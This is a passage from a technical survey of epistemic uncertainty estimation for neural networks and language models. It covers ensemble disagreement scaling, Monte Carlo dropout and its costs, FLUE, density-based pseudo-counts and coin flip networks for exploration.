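c × (1 − 1/S) × N^(−γ)

If α is larger than γ, the gain from the larger model shrinks faster, and the ensemble wins once each member has more than N* parameters:

N* = [ a(1 − S^(−α)) / (c(1 − 1/S)) ]^(1/(α − γ))

The same reasoning applies to any two ensemble sizes, so the larger ensemble always performs better eventually if both laws continue to hold. A fairer comparison is with a single model that uses the same compute optimally, with √S times as many parameters and √S times as much data. This raises the threshold, because 2a(1 − S^(−α/2)) replaces a(1 − S^(−α)) in the formula.

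The estimate of N* is too uncertain to plan a training run around. The exponents α and γ are close, so 1/(α − γ) is large and magnifies small errors. With the fitted exponents for Pythia, 0.191 and 0.138, a 10% error in a/c changes N* about sixfold. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that two Pythia models start to beat one larger model on the same data somewhere between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters each. For DataDecide with matched training compute, their range is 20 billion to 750 billion. Both ranges account only for uncertainty about the floor.

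In the direct measurements on ordinary text, most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger single model, although the gap generally narrowed with model size. The result also depends on which larger model is used for comparison, as one DataDecide pair shows. Its two members had 371 million parameters each, and their pooled loss was 0.5594 nats per byte. A model with 759 million parameters and the same training data did worse, at 0.5650. A model with 598 million parameters, trained on more data with almost the same total compute as the pair, tied with it. All of these models were intermediate checkpoints that had not finished their training schedules. On specialized text, where members disagree more, many ensembles had a lower loss than the larger model.

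The idea that a larger model can replace an ensemble goes back to work on image classifiers. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that had the same Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). For each image, they calculated how much each option improved on a single small network. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set, so the ensemble and the wide network helped with mostly the same images. Averaging the members' predictions improves the Brier score by exactly the variance among those predictions, so disagreement among the members indicated where a larger network would do better.

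Abe and colleagues also questioned whether disagreement adds anything to the members' own uncertainty. Members disagreed more on images from a shifted source than on familiar ones, but the difference almost vanished when the researchers compared images on which the members were, on average, equally unsure. The shifted images showed the same kinds of object as the training data. Hofman and colleagues used images much further from the training data, which may be why they found a clear benefit from ensembles.

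Ravanbakhsh and colleagues present their crossover as evidence against the view that a larger model can match an ensemble. Their measurements are more favorable to that view than their extrapolation is, since the larger model usually has the lower loss on ordinary text at the sizes tested. Their measurements differ from the older results in the comparison of scores. In the larger public language models, the spread carried information about reducible loss that a single model's entropy did not.

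### When training data are scarce

The comparison changes when models see the same text many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, expect this to become common, because the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year and the supply of web text by about 3%. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. Training longer or enlarging the model eventually raised the loss through overfitting. With much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the loss fell steadily with model size toward an estimated limit of 3.43.

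The limit for ensembles of 300-million-parameter models was lower, at 3.34, and three members were enough to beat the best possible result from a single model of any size. The limit fell to 3.27 when members trained for more passes with less weight decay, which made each one more overfitted. Increasing both the size and the number of members gave an estimated limit of 3.17. Ensembles of 150-million-parameter models, however, had a worse limit than a single model of increasing size, which fits the idea that members share the errors caused by lack of capacity, so adding more members cannot remove them.

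The advantage also appeared in a setting closer to practice, when Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. One of these models alone averaged 35.8%, and a single model trained on the full collection averaged 39.2%.

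A theory by Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, helps explain why repetition favors ensembles. They analyze a simplified model in which the expected squared error of an ensemble of M members is

shared error + (one member's error − shared error) / M

The error again divides into a part the members share, which their disagreement can't reveal, and a part that differs between them, which it can. In the case the paper solves, where each member has as many parameters as there are training examples, the differing part keeps growing during long training while the shared part stays bounded. Overfitting therefore adds mostly error that pooling the members removes. In the paper's experiments with language models on 100 million tokens, four pooled models had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model of twice the width, for the same training compute.

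*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of ensemble members as a quantity to choose, along with model size and the number of passes through the data. With 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe for single models reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations, and its loss rose with more compute. The paper's recipe reached 3.27 with the same 10¹⁹ operations and less than 3.20 with ten times as many. Some of the improvement comes from better learning rates and weight decay, but the loss continues to fall because of the added members.

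The models that these three studies trained from scratch had at most 1.6 billion unique tokens to learn from, compared with 15 trillion for the 70-billion-parameter example. The results strongly support using ensembles where suitable text has run out, for instance in a specialized field or a language with little written material. Ensemble members that overfit more also disagree more, but the studies measured only how well the ensembles predict text and answer questions, not whether this disagreement is a better guide to epistemic uncertainty.

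### The case for a collapse

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, takes a more pessimistic view of declining disagreement. The argument starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Each of these sub-ensembles averages the predictions of its own networks, and as it grows, its average approaches the average over all possible training runs. Every sub-ensemble approaches the same average, so the disagreement between them goes to zero. The total disagreement among the individual networks has not changed:

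total disagreement = disagreement between sub-ensembles + disagreement within them

It has only moved inside the sub-ensembles, where someone who sees only their averaged outputs cannot measure it.

Kirsch suggests that a wide neural network behaves like one of these sub-ensembles, a hypothesis called implicit ensembling. Its layers add up contributions from many units, which may act like small models whose predictions the network averages. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its disagreement would understate their epistemic uncertainty.

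The experiments on explicit ensembles confirm the mathematics. In a small curve-fitting problem, disagreement among ten sub-ensembles shrank steadily as each grew from 1 to 64 networks, even far from the training points. Kirsch also divided 24 image classifiers into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, their disagreement on unfamiliar images decreased, and the AUROC for detecting those images slowly fell. Part of that decline may be because the largest groups left only two predictions to compare.

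The evidence that single networks behave this way is weaker. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and made the networks progressively wider. Mutual information fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy hardly changed. The AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing improved slightly, so the smaller scores still ranked the images at least as well as before.

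If wide networks contain hidden ensembles, it should be possible to extract them. Kirsch took a single wide digit classifier and learned ten masks, each keeping a different subset of its weights. The ten sub-models disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks, but the extracted ensemble was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the entropy of the original network. The training procedure also rewarded the masks for being different, which weakens the evidence that the diversity was already there. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that rewarding a language model for disagreeing with another increased the spread 2.3 to 2.7 times, but that the models' own predictions got worse, which offset 93% to 106% of the increase.

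For large pretrained image classifiers, Kirsch used a simpler method. These networks average information from different parts of the image just before classifying it, and removing that step gives a separate prediction for each part. Disagreement between these predictions was in some respects a better guide to accuracy than the original network's entropy, but calibration was usually worse, and results varied between networks. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising, and says they do not prove that implicit ensembling is the cause.

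Disagreement does not always fall as models grow. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that it fell with size in vision transformers. In an older type of image classifier, it rose with size under a method that learns a distribution over the weights, while the trend was weak or flat under Monte Carlo dropout. The trend therefore depends partly on the estimation method.

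Kirsch and Ravanbakhsh et al. agree that members of an ensemble tend to disagree less as models grow, and that low disagreement does not mean there is little left to learn. Kirsch argues that the uncertainty that disagreement misses is averaged away inside each network, so a method that looks inside one model might recover it. Ravanbakhsh et al. instead attribute most of it to error that all the members share, so looking for differences between or within members will not expose it.

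They also point to different trends in the share of error that disagreement captures. The digit classifiers became wider without becoming more accurate, so their disagreement probably fell faster than their error. In the language models, error fell faster than disagreement, probably because language models continue to benefit from more capacity, while the digit classifiers already had enough.

The rate at which disagreement declines gives some indication of how much implicit ensembling could explain the language-model results. Averaging independent sub-models divides the variance of their predictions by the number of sub-models. If that number grew in proportion to a network's parameters, a tenfold larger network would lose about 90% of its disagreement. If it grew with the square root of the parameter count, the loss would be about 68%. The measured loss is 24% to 37%. Some internal averaging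 may still take place, but disagreement is far from collapsing at practical sizes.

Because ensemble disagreement declines as models grow, a fixed threshold for flagging tokens must be reset for each model size. By Delphi's power law, the average spread of a 1-billion-parameter ensemble is about 1.6 times that of a 10-billion-parameter one, so a threshold set on the small models would flag fewer tokens on the large ones. The threshold must also be reset for each way of building the ensemble, because members that share most of their training or differ only in small adapters disagree much less than independent ones.

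## What Monte Carlo dropout costs, and why it fits large language models poorly

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, so it avoids the extra training runs and copies of the weights that an ensemble requires. It does not save computation at prediction time, and it relies on dropout, which developers of large language models have mostly stopped using in training.

### Keeping dropout on

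Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At every training step, it sets each unit's output to zero with probability p, the dropout rate, and usually divides the remaining outputs by 1 − p so that their average stays the same. The pattern of kept and dropped units, or mask, changes from step to step, so no unit can depend on particular others. At prediction time, dropout is normally off and the network uses all its units.

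Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

1. Train a network with dropout as usual.
2. For a new input, draw a random mask and run the network with it.
3. Repeat with fresh masks until there are K predictions.
4. Average the predictions, and calculate their mutual information as if they came from K ensemble members. For a numerical output, use their variance.

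The loop takes only a few lines of code, which the 2015 poster *What my deep model doesn't know* includes in full. Averaging over masks also slightly improved the accuracy of existing image classifiers. In the poster's best case, the error rate fell from 7.95% to 7.71%.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. In one demonstration, they rotated an image of a handwritten 1, and at some angles the network classified it as a 5. A single pass could give the 5 a high probability, but over 100 passes the scores of the competing digits varied so much that they overlapped.

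### The Bayesian argument

Variational inference replaces the posterior over the weights with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to bring it as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Gal and Ghahramani chose the distribution that dropout produces. Each weight matrix is

W = M · diag(z)

where M is a learned matrix and z is a random list of zeros and ones, so every zero removes one column of M. Bringing q close to the posterior then means minimizing

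−E_q[log p(D | θ)] + KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The left-hand term is the loss on the training data, averaged over masks. Dropout training estimates it by drawing one mask for each example. The divergence from the prior is approximately equivalent to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training a network with dropout and weight decay therefore already performs this optimization, and each mask drawn at prediction time gives a sample from q.

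According to *Variational Bayesian dropout pitfalls and fixes*, the objective in this argument is ill-defined because the approximating distribution is singular relative to the true posterior. For a given M, dropout can produce only a finite number of weight settings, and a posterior over continuous weights gives any finite set a probability of zero. The divergence between the two distributions is therefore infinite whatever M is.

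The approximation is also crude in practice. Every sample is the same network with some units missing, which is consistent with Fort and colleagues' finding that dropout variants make much the same predictions as the original network. For networks with one hidden layer, there is a proof that in some simple cases Monte Carlo dropout cannot show increased uncertainty between two separate clusters of training data, even though a true posterior would.

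### What K passes cost

For the 70-billion-parameter example, the costs of ten masks and ten ensemble members compare as follows.

| Cost | One model | Ten masks | Ten-member ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Weight memory | 140 GB | 140 GB | 1.4 TB |
| Generation compute, per token | 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations | 1.4 × 10¹² operations | 1.4 × 10¹² operations |
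| Key-value cache, per 8,192-token text | 2.7 GB | 27 GB | 27 GB |

The cache grows because a mask in one layer affects all the layers above it. Dropping units in layer 1 changes the input to layer 2, and so changes the keys and values that layer 2 computes for that token. The passes can therefore share only the keys and values from below the lowest layer with dropout. If every layer has dropout, the model has to process the whole prompt separately for each mask and store nearly a full cache for each. A mask also has to stay the same for every token in the text to represent a single setting of the weights, whereas standard dropout code draws a new one at each position.

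One could instead process the prompt once without dropout and apply the masks only to the newest token. That would need only one cache, but the estimate would omit uncertainty about how to interpret the earlier text.

Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run concurrently, so the user need wait no longer than for one pass. For a language model on an otherwise idle machine, with one user and a text of 8,192 tokens, a single pass reads 143 GB of weights and cache for each new token. Running ten masks in one batch reads the weights only once, for a total of 167 GB, or 17% more, so generation should be only slightly slower. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, though, so processing the prompt with ten masks could take close to ten times as long.

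On a busy server, other users' texts already fill the batch. A server with enough memory for the caches of 52 such texts can hold only five if each text needs ten masks, so it serves about a tenth as many users. Scoring finished texts takes less memory, because the passes can run one after another and don't have to keep their caches, but it takes the same amount of arithmetic.

### Dropout in the last layer only

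Most of this overhead disappears if dropout is applied only just before the output layer. The network then runs once up to its last hidden state, and only the final multiplication, which turns that state into a score for each vocabulary token, is repeated for each mask. With a width of 8,192 and Apertus's vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each multiplication takes about 2.1 billion operations, or 1.5% of a full pass. Nine extra masks add about 14% to the compute, compared with 900% for nine extra full passes, and all ten masks share one cache.

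Gal and Ghahramani used dropout in this position for the rotated digit, since image classifiers of the time usually had it there. The masks can then only vary how the network combines its final features, so if the lower layers represent an unfamiliar input as if it were familiar, none of the masks will correct that.

The variance of a token's score can even be calculated without sampling. The score is a sum of contributions a₁, a₂ and so on from the units of the last hidden state, and with dropout rate p its variance is

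p/(1 − p) × (a₁² + a₂² + …)

In 2023, researchers timed this kind of shortcut on text classifiers, including one built on the language model BERT. They saved the output of the lower layers and ran only the last part of the network with 50 dropout masks. The forward passes still took about ten times as long as plain softmax, which uses the output probabilities from one pass. Softmax was competitive, and sometimes better, at identifying texts too uncertain to classify. The classifiers were far smaller than current language models, so their final layers probably made up a larger share of the total work. The test also measured abstention on familiar kinds of text, where a single network usually does well.

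### Language models trained without dropout

Monte Carlo dropout assumes that the network was trained with dropout. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 to 2020, used a dropout rate of 0.1. Raschka (2025), in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, reports that most models after GPT-2 have abandoned dropout, including gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. This is probably because large language models are usually trained on each piece of text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit.

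Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether dropout still helps under these conditions. They trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using dropout rates from 0 to 0.3. The models without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and higher rates did more damage. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than using none. The largest of these models is small by current standards, but the result agrees with what developers of larger models do.

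*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also reports that transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, did considerably better without dropout. A small LSTM reached a validation loss of 5.9 without dropout and 6.5 with it, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

Dropout may still be useful when training text is scarce. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists tuned dropout among the proposed remedies for overfitting on repeated data. Fine-tuning often repeats its data too, and Liu and colleagues used dropout during fine-tuning even for models pretrained without it. Monte Carlo dropout is easier to justify for models fine-tuned this way, although a short fine-tuning run may not adapt the whole network to dropped units.

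### Forcing dropout on

Dropout can be turned on in a model trained without it, and the model's predictions will vary. But the Bayesian argument no longer applies, because training did not fit the masked networks to the data. The variation then measures how sensitive a prediction is to random damage. This may be related to what the model has not learned, but that would need testing for each model. The damage can also make the predictions worse, so it is safer to take the answer from a normal pass and use the masked passes only for the uncertainty score.

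*Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) used forced dropout while training small "student" models to imitate larger "teachers". The method skips a training update when the teacher's mutual information is high relative to its own recent scores and the student's is low. To calculate the scores, the researchers switched on every dropout layer and set attention dropout, which randomly removes links between tokens, to 0.1, then restored the original settings.

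To check that the scores were not stuck at zero, the study ran three passes on 500 sequences with two teachers. Every sequence had a positive score, averaging 0.049 nats for GPT2-XL and 0.152 for OPT-2.7B, and the probability of the top token moved by 0.07 to 0.08 between passes. This is a weak test, since any random disturbance that affects the output gives a positive score. GPT-2 was also pretrained with dropout, and the check did not cover the study's newer teachers, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen2.

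The evidence that the scores identified bad teaching is also weak. On one dataset, the teacher's answers averaged 25.2 out of 100 for factuality when the rule skipped an update and 28.6 when it did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. In one set of experiments, skipping updates improved the average results of all five students with Sengupta and colleagues' own training loss but lowered all five averages with the most common distillation loss.

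Three extra passes lengthened one round of training on an instruction dataset by 42%, from 5,520 seconds to 7,860. Seven passes lengthened it by about 98%. The increase with three passes was 106% for chat, 148% for mathematics and 170% for code. Sengupta and colleagues advise against the method for very large teachers or long texts, and suggest using the entropy from a single pass instead.

### The dropout rate and the amount of data

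The size of the variation depends on the dropout rate. In the formula for the last layer, changing p from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance by nine without changing what the network has learned. Comparing scores only with other scores from the same model, as Sengupta and colleagues do, reduces this problem. A fixed threshold is meaningful only if there is a good reason for the chosen dropout rate.

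Osband raised a related objection in 2016, that the variation need not shrink as data accumulate. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives a short proof. Suppose one trains a network with a fixed dropout rate, then copies every training example 100 times and trains again. The average loss for any setting of the weights is unchanged, so the best weights are the same, and so is the variation between masks. A Bayesian with 100 times as many independent observations would be much more certain. The uncertainty in an average estimated from noisy measurements, for example, would fall to a tenth.

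Osband and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, since real datasets do not consist of copies, but a similar problem arises with new data. Once a dataset is large enough to be representative, adding more data of the same kind barely changes the average loss.

An experiment by Gal and Ghahramani shows a possible symptom. They trained an agent to move around a simple simulated world, drawing one dropout mask for each action so that the network's uncertainty would drive exploration. The agent needed 25 batches of training to reach a reward that took a conventional agent 175. After about 1,000 batches it seemed to stop improving. They attribute this to the agent still sampling random moves.

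The standard reply is that the rate should not be fixed. One can try several rates and keep the one that gives the best predictions on held-out data, but this means training a network for each rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, instead let the network learn a rate for each layer. Ordinary masks consist of zeros and ones, which gives training no smooth way to adjust p, so they use values between 0 and 1 that usually lie close to one end. The loss also gains a term for each layer, proportional to

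−(u/N) × H(p)

where u is the number of units, N the number of training examples and H(p) the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. This entropy is highest at 0.5, so the term pulls the rate toward 0.5, but the pull weakens as N grows. Copying the dataset now does make a difference. In a test on a simple curve, the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but point out that it comes with no guarantee of how quickly the uncertainty shrinks or how close it gets to the exact Bayesian answer.

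The reply is less helpful for large language models. With 15 trillion training tokens and layers of 8,192 units, u/N is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too small to raise the learned dropout rate noticeably. Since dropout also makes single-pass pretraining worse, the learned rate would probably end up near zero. Monte Carlo dropout would then give an estimate of almost no epistemic uncertainty, even though separately trained language models still disagree measurably.

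Choosing the dropout rate after training, as *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) suggests for a related form of dropout, may lead to the same result. The method picks the rate at which the model best predicts held-out data, and that rate could easily be close to zero for a well-calibrated model trained without dropout.

Variation can also shrink for reasons unrelated to data. If a score of fixed size is spread evenly over n units, the variance in the last-layer formula is proportional to 1/n, so the score varies less in a wider layer, however little the network has learned. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports that in image classifiers, the epistemic uncertainty from both Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles collapsed as the networks grew, sometimes even with little training data, when theory predicts high uncertainty.

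### FLUE, a single-pass approximation

Gao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUE*, try to imitate Monte Carlo dropout in a single forward pass. They observe that neighboring layers in the upper part of a language model often have similar hidden states. FLUE mixes the hidden states from a run of such layers, using random positive weights that add up to 1. Each mixture goes through the output layer and gives one sample, so ten samples require only ten small extra calculations and no additional cache. A small learned model then combines the uncertainty at each token into one score for the whole answer.

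The proof that FLUE approximates dropout covers only a limiting case where the layers are identical and the random weights are all equal. The samples would not differ in that case, so the proof gives little information about how FLUE behaves in practice.

FLUE was faster than two methods that generate several answers per question. On questions from the SQuAD 2.0 reading test, FLUE took 15 minutes with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, took 76 minutes with ten answers per question. Length-normalized entropy, which averages token uncertainty over the sampled answers, took 107 minutes.

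The table shows how well each method distinguished wrong answers from right ones, as the average AUROC over eight language models.

| Questions | FLUE | Semantic entropy | Length-normalized entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.808 | 0.767 | 0.761 |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 0.775 | 0.751 | 0.763 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 0.800 | 0.754 | 0.693 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.770 | 0.869 | 0.611 |
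| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.807 | 0.867 | 0.611 |

FLUE did best on three of the five datasets, but some of its advantage may come from using a learned model to combine the token scores, which the other two methods don't do. Its results also varied between language models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the newest one tested, its AUROC averaged only 0.635 over the five datasets, compared with 0.805 for semantic entropy.

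The timings and accuracy results don't include Monte Carlo dropout, so they don't show how closely FLUE approximates it. FLUE estimates the entropy of the prediction, which measures total uncertainty, not epistemic uncertainty alone.

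## Pseudo-counts: the density and batching problems, and the coin-flip replacement

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both need several predictions for each input. A pseudo-count, which estimates how often a model has in effect seen an input, avoids this. It can stand in for epistemic uncertainty because a model has usually learned least about the inputs it has seen least often. Researchers developed pseudo-counts to help reinforcement learning agents explore. The original version needs normalized probabilities and a separate model update for every observation. A newer method, the coin flip network, needs neither, and two research groups have used it in training language models.

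### Why uncertainty falls with the count

Suppose a slot machine's payouts have variance σ², and a player estimates the average payout from n independent plays. The sum of the payouts has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the variance of the average is σ²/n. The typical error is the square root of this, so it falls as 1/√n.

An agent can use this by counting its visits to each state of its environment. It adds an exploration bonus of β/√N to the reward for reaching a state it has visited N times, where β sets the strength of the bonus. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that, when the number of states is small, this bonus guarantees a limit on how much worse the agent does than the best possible one. Bonuses that shrink as fast as 1/N don't guarantee this, because the agent stops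 exploring too soon.

Exact counts are useless for images and text because almost nothing repeats exactly. Changing one pixel makes a new image, and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ different ten-token texts. Nearly every new input would have a count of zero, whether or not it resembled the training data.

### From probabilities to counts

Bellemare and colleagues' solution starts from a density model, which assigns a normalized probability to each input. Let p be the probability of an input before the model trains on it, and q the probability after one update on that input. If the model were simply keeping a tally, with N sightings of the input among n observations, the two probabilities would be

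p = N/n and q = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

The method treats N and n as unknowns and solves for them. The left equation gives N = pn. Substituting this into the right one gives n = (1 − q)/(q − p), and therefore

N = p(1 − q)/(q − p)

For an input seen twice in 100 observations, p is 0.02 and q is 3/101, or about 0.0297. The formula gives the correct counts, n = 100 and N = 2.

The formula becomes useful when the model generalizes. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to an image it has never seen. If training on the image raises the probability only to 0.00101, the pseudo-count is about 100, because the model has already learned most of what the image contains from similar ones. If the probability doubles to 0.002, the pseudo-count is about 1.

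Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the real count, even though the cars were in different places each time. But it was only a fraction of the real count, and that fraction differed between the far side and the starting point. Pseudo-counts are therefore better for ranking inputs than for estimating how often something has happened.

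They are also related to the information-based measures of uncertainty. The increase in log probability, log q − log p, is the prediction gain, and the pseudo-count is approximately 1/(e^gain − 1). For a Bayesian mixture of density models, Bellemare and colleagues prove that

information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1/N

Information gain is how far the posterior moves when the model is updated on the same input again, and its average over possible observations is the mutual information. A high pseudo-count therefore means the model would learn little from another update on that input.

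The bonus made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, an agent with the bonus learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

### Three requirements, and why batches break the formula

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) lists three requirements a density model must meet for the formula to work.

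The density model's probabilities must be normalized, meaning they add up to 1 over all possible inputs. Many powerful models produce only a relative score. If an update raises an input's score by 1% but raises the total over all inputs by 2%, the input's probability falls, and we can't detect this from the score alone.

An input's probability must also rise when the model sees it again. If q equals p, the pseudo-count is infinite, and if q is lower than p, it is negative.

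Finally, the model must update exactly once per visit. This conflicts with the way people normally train neural networks, which is on batches of many examples, often several times over. The same input with two sightings in 100 shows what goes wrong:

| Update between p and q | q | Pseudo-count | Bonus, 1/√N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One copy of the input | 3/101 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Four copies | 6/104 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
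| One copy in a batch of 32 items | 3/132 | 7.2 | 0.37 |
| One copy in a batch of 64 items | 3/164 | −11.5 | undefined |

The formula is based on the rise in probability from one sighting. Four copies of the input raise its probability about four times as much, so the input looks four times rarer than it is. In a batch of 32, the other 31 items take up probability and offset most of the rise. In a batch of 64, the other 63 more than cancel it.

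For a simple tally, one could correct the formula because the number of copies and the batch size are known. The same correction doesn't work for a neural network, because each item in the batch changes the probability of every other item by an unknown amount.

Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, made a neural version work with several compromises. They used PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel of an image from the earlier ones and so gives the image a normalized probability. They trained it on one frame at a time, in the order the agent saw them. Because each agent step required two evaluations and an update, they cut the network from 15 blocks with 128 feature maps each to 2 blocks with 16, and shrank the images to 42 × 42 pixels in eight shades of gray.

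Two more problems came from the optimizer. For pseudo-counts to grow in step with real counts, the prediction gain has to shrink as 1/n, but the network trained poorly when its learning rate fell that fast. They kept the rate constant and multiplied the gain by 0.1/√n instead. The probability also sometimes fell after an update, and they counted those negative gains as zero. The result was

N = 1/(exp(0.1 × n^(−1/2) × max(gain, 0)) − 1)

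An agent with this bonus reached a higher top score than one with the older density model in 52 of 57 Atari games. Ostrovski and colleagues saved time with a second type of agent by calculating the bonus on only a quarter of the steps. The bonus was clearly useful, but they chose its scale by trying different settings on difficult games, so there was little reason left to treat the bonus as a count.

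A language model already meets the normalization requirement, since the product of its token probabilities is a normalized probability for the whole text. The obstacle is having to update the model on each text separately. Training on one text and then evaluating it again takes about 8 operations per parameter per token, four times as many as a forward pass, and the texts must be processed one at a time. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, reject density models for language models because of the computation required and the difficulty of measuring how much a single text changes the probabilities.

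### Counting with coin flips

Lobel and colleagues get the count from random labels, without any probabilities:

1. Each time an input appears, flip d coins, record them as a list of +1s and −1s, and store the list with the input. If the input appears again, flip new coins.
2. Train a network to predict the stored lists from the inputs, using squared error.
3. To score an input, run the network once, square each of its d outputs and average the squares. The result estimates 1/N, and its square root is the exploration bonus.

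The network cannot predict random flips, so its squared error on a repeated input is lowest when it outputs the average of all the lists stored with that input. A single flip has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of n flips has variance 1/n, by the same reasoning as for the slot machine. The more often an input has appeared, the more its flips cancel out and the closer the outputs are to zero.

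Here is an input seen three times, with four coins per visit:

| | Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Coin 3 | Coin 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First visit | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Second visit | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Third visit | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Square of average | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1 | 1/9 |

The squares average 1/3, which gives a count of exactly 3, but this took some luck. There was a 32% chance that none of the four coins would land the same way all three times, which would have made the average 1/9 and the count 9. More coins reduce the error. With 20 coins, the average for this input would be 0.33 with a standard error of 0.09, so the count would typically be between 2.4 and 4. Any random labels with mean 0 and variance 1 would work, but Lobel and colleagues prove that coin flips give the least noisy estimate.

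Ordinary batches suffice because the count is stored in the labels. If an input has been seen twice and four more copies arrive in one batch, each copy has its own new list of coin flips, and the best output becomes the average over all six lists. The other items in the batch have their own labels and don't affect that average. Training on the same stored example ten times still counts as one visit, because its label stays the same. An implementation must therefore keep each example's original flips when reusing it. If it flipped new coins each time, the network would average over more and more flips, and every input would eventually look familiar.

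All this describes a network that fits its training data perfectly. On new inputs, the estimate depends on how the network generalizes. The linear case gives some idea of this. If the network is a linear function of a feature vector φ, and Φ is the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors in the training data, the expected estimate is

φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ

This equals 1/N when every state has its own feature. Otherwise, it measures how much of the data lies in the same direction as φ.

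The network would tend to output values near zero for a completely unfamiliar input, as it does for very common ones, so the two are hard to tell apart. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a second network with frozen random weights, scaled so that a new input starts with a count of about 1. Training gradually cancels this contribution for inputs in the data. They also train more often on inputs that seem rare, because common ones would otherwise dominate training.

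The researchers tested the counts in a grid world where the agent sees only images but the true number of visits to each state, N, is known. After 100,000 steps, the coin flip network's bonuses closely matched the true values of 1/√N. PixelCNN's bonuses were on the wrong scale and were about the same for states visited once and states visited 25 times.

### Random network distillation

The main competing method in those tests was random network distillation, from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). It also trains a network on random labels, but the labels come from a second network with fixed random weights, so the same input always has the same label. The bonus is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, which tends to be large for inputs unlike those in the training data.

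A bonus based on errors in predicting what happens next can trap an agent at a source of noise, such as a television showing static. The output of a fixed network has no randomness, so the agent can in principle learn to predict it for any image it sees often enough. The method works with ordinary batches and adds little computation. On the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained with this method often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

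The weakness of random network distillation is that it doesn't specify how fast the bonus should fall. A coin flip network that fits its data has an expected squared output of 1/N for a state visited N times, whereas the distillation error depends on the architecture, the optimizer and the length of training. In the grid world, Lobel and colleagues found that the distillation bonus was much noisier than the coin flip network's and fell faster than 1/√N for frequently visited states. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) adds that random network distillation needs a well-initialized random network, and that its bonus disappears over time as the trained network learns to generalize.

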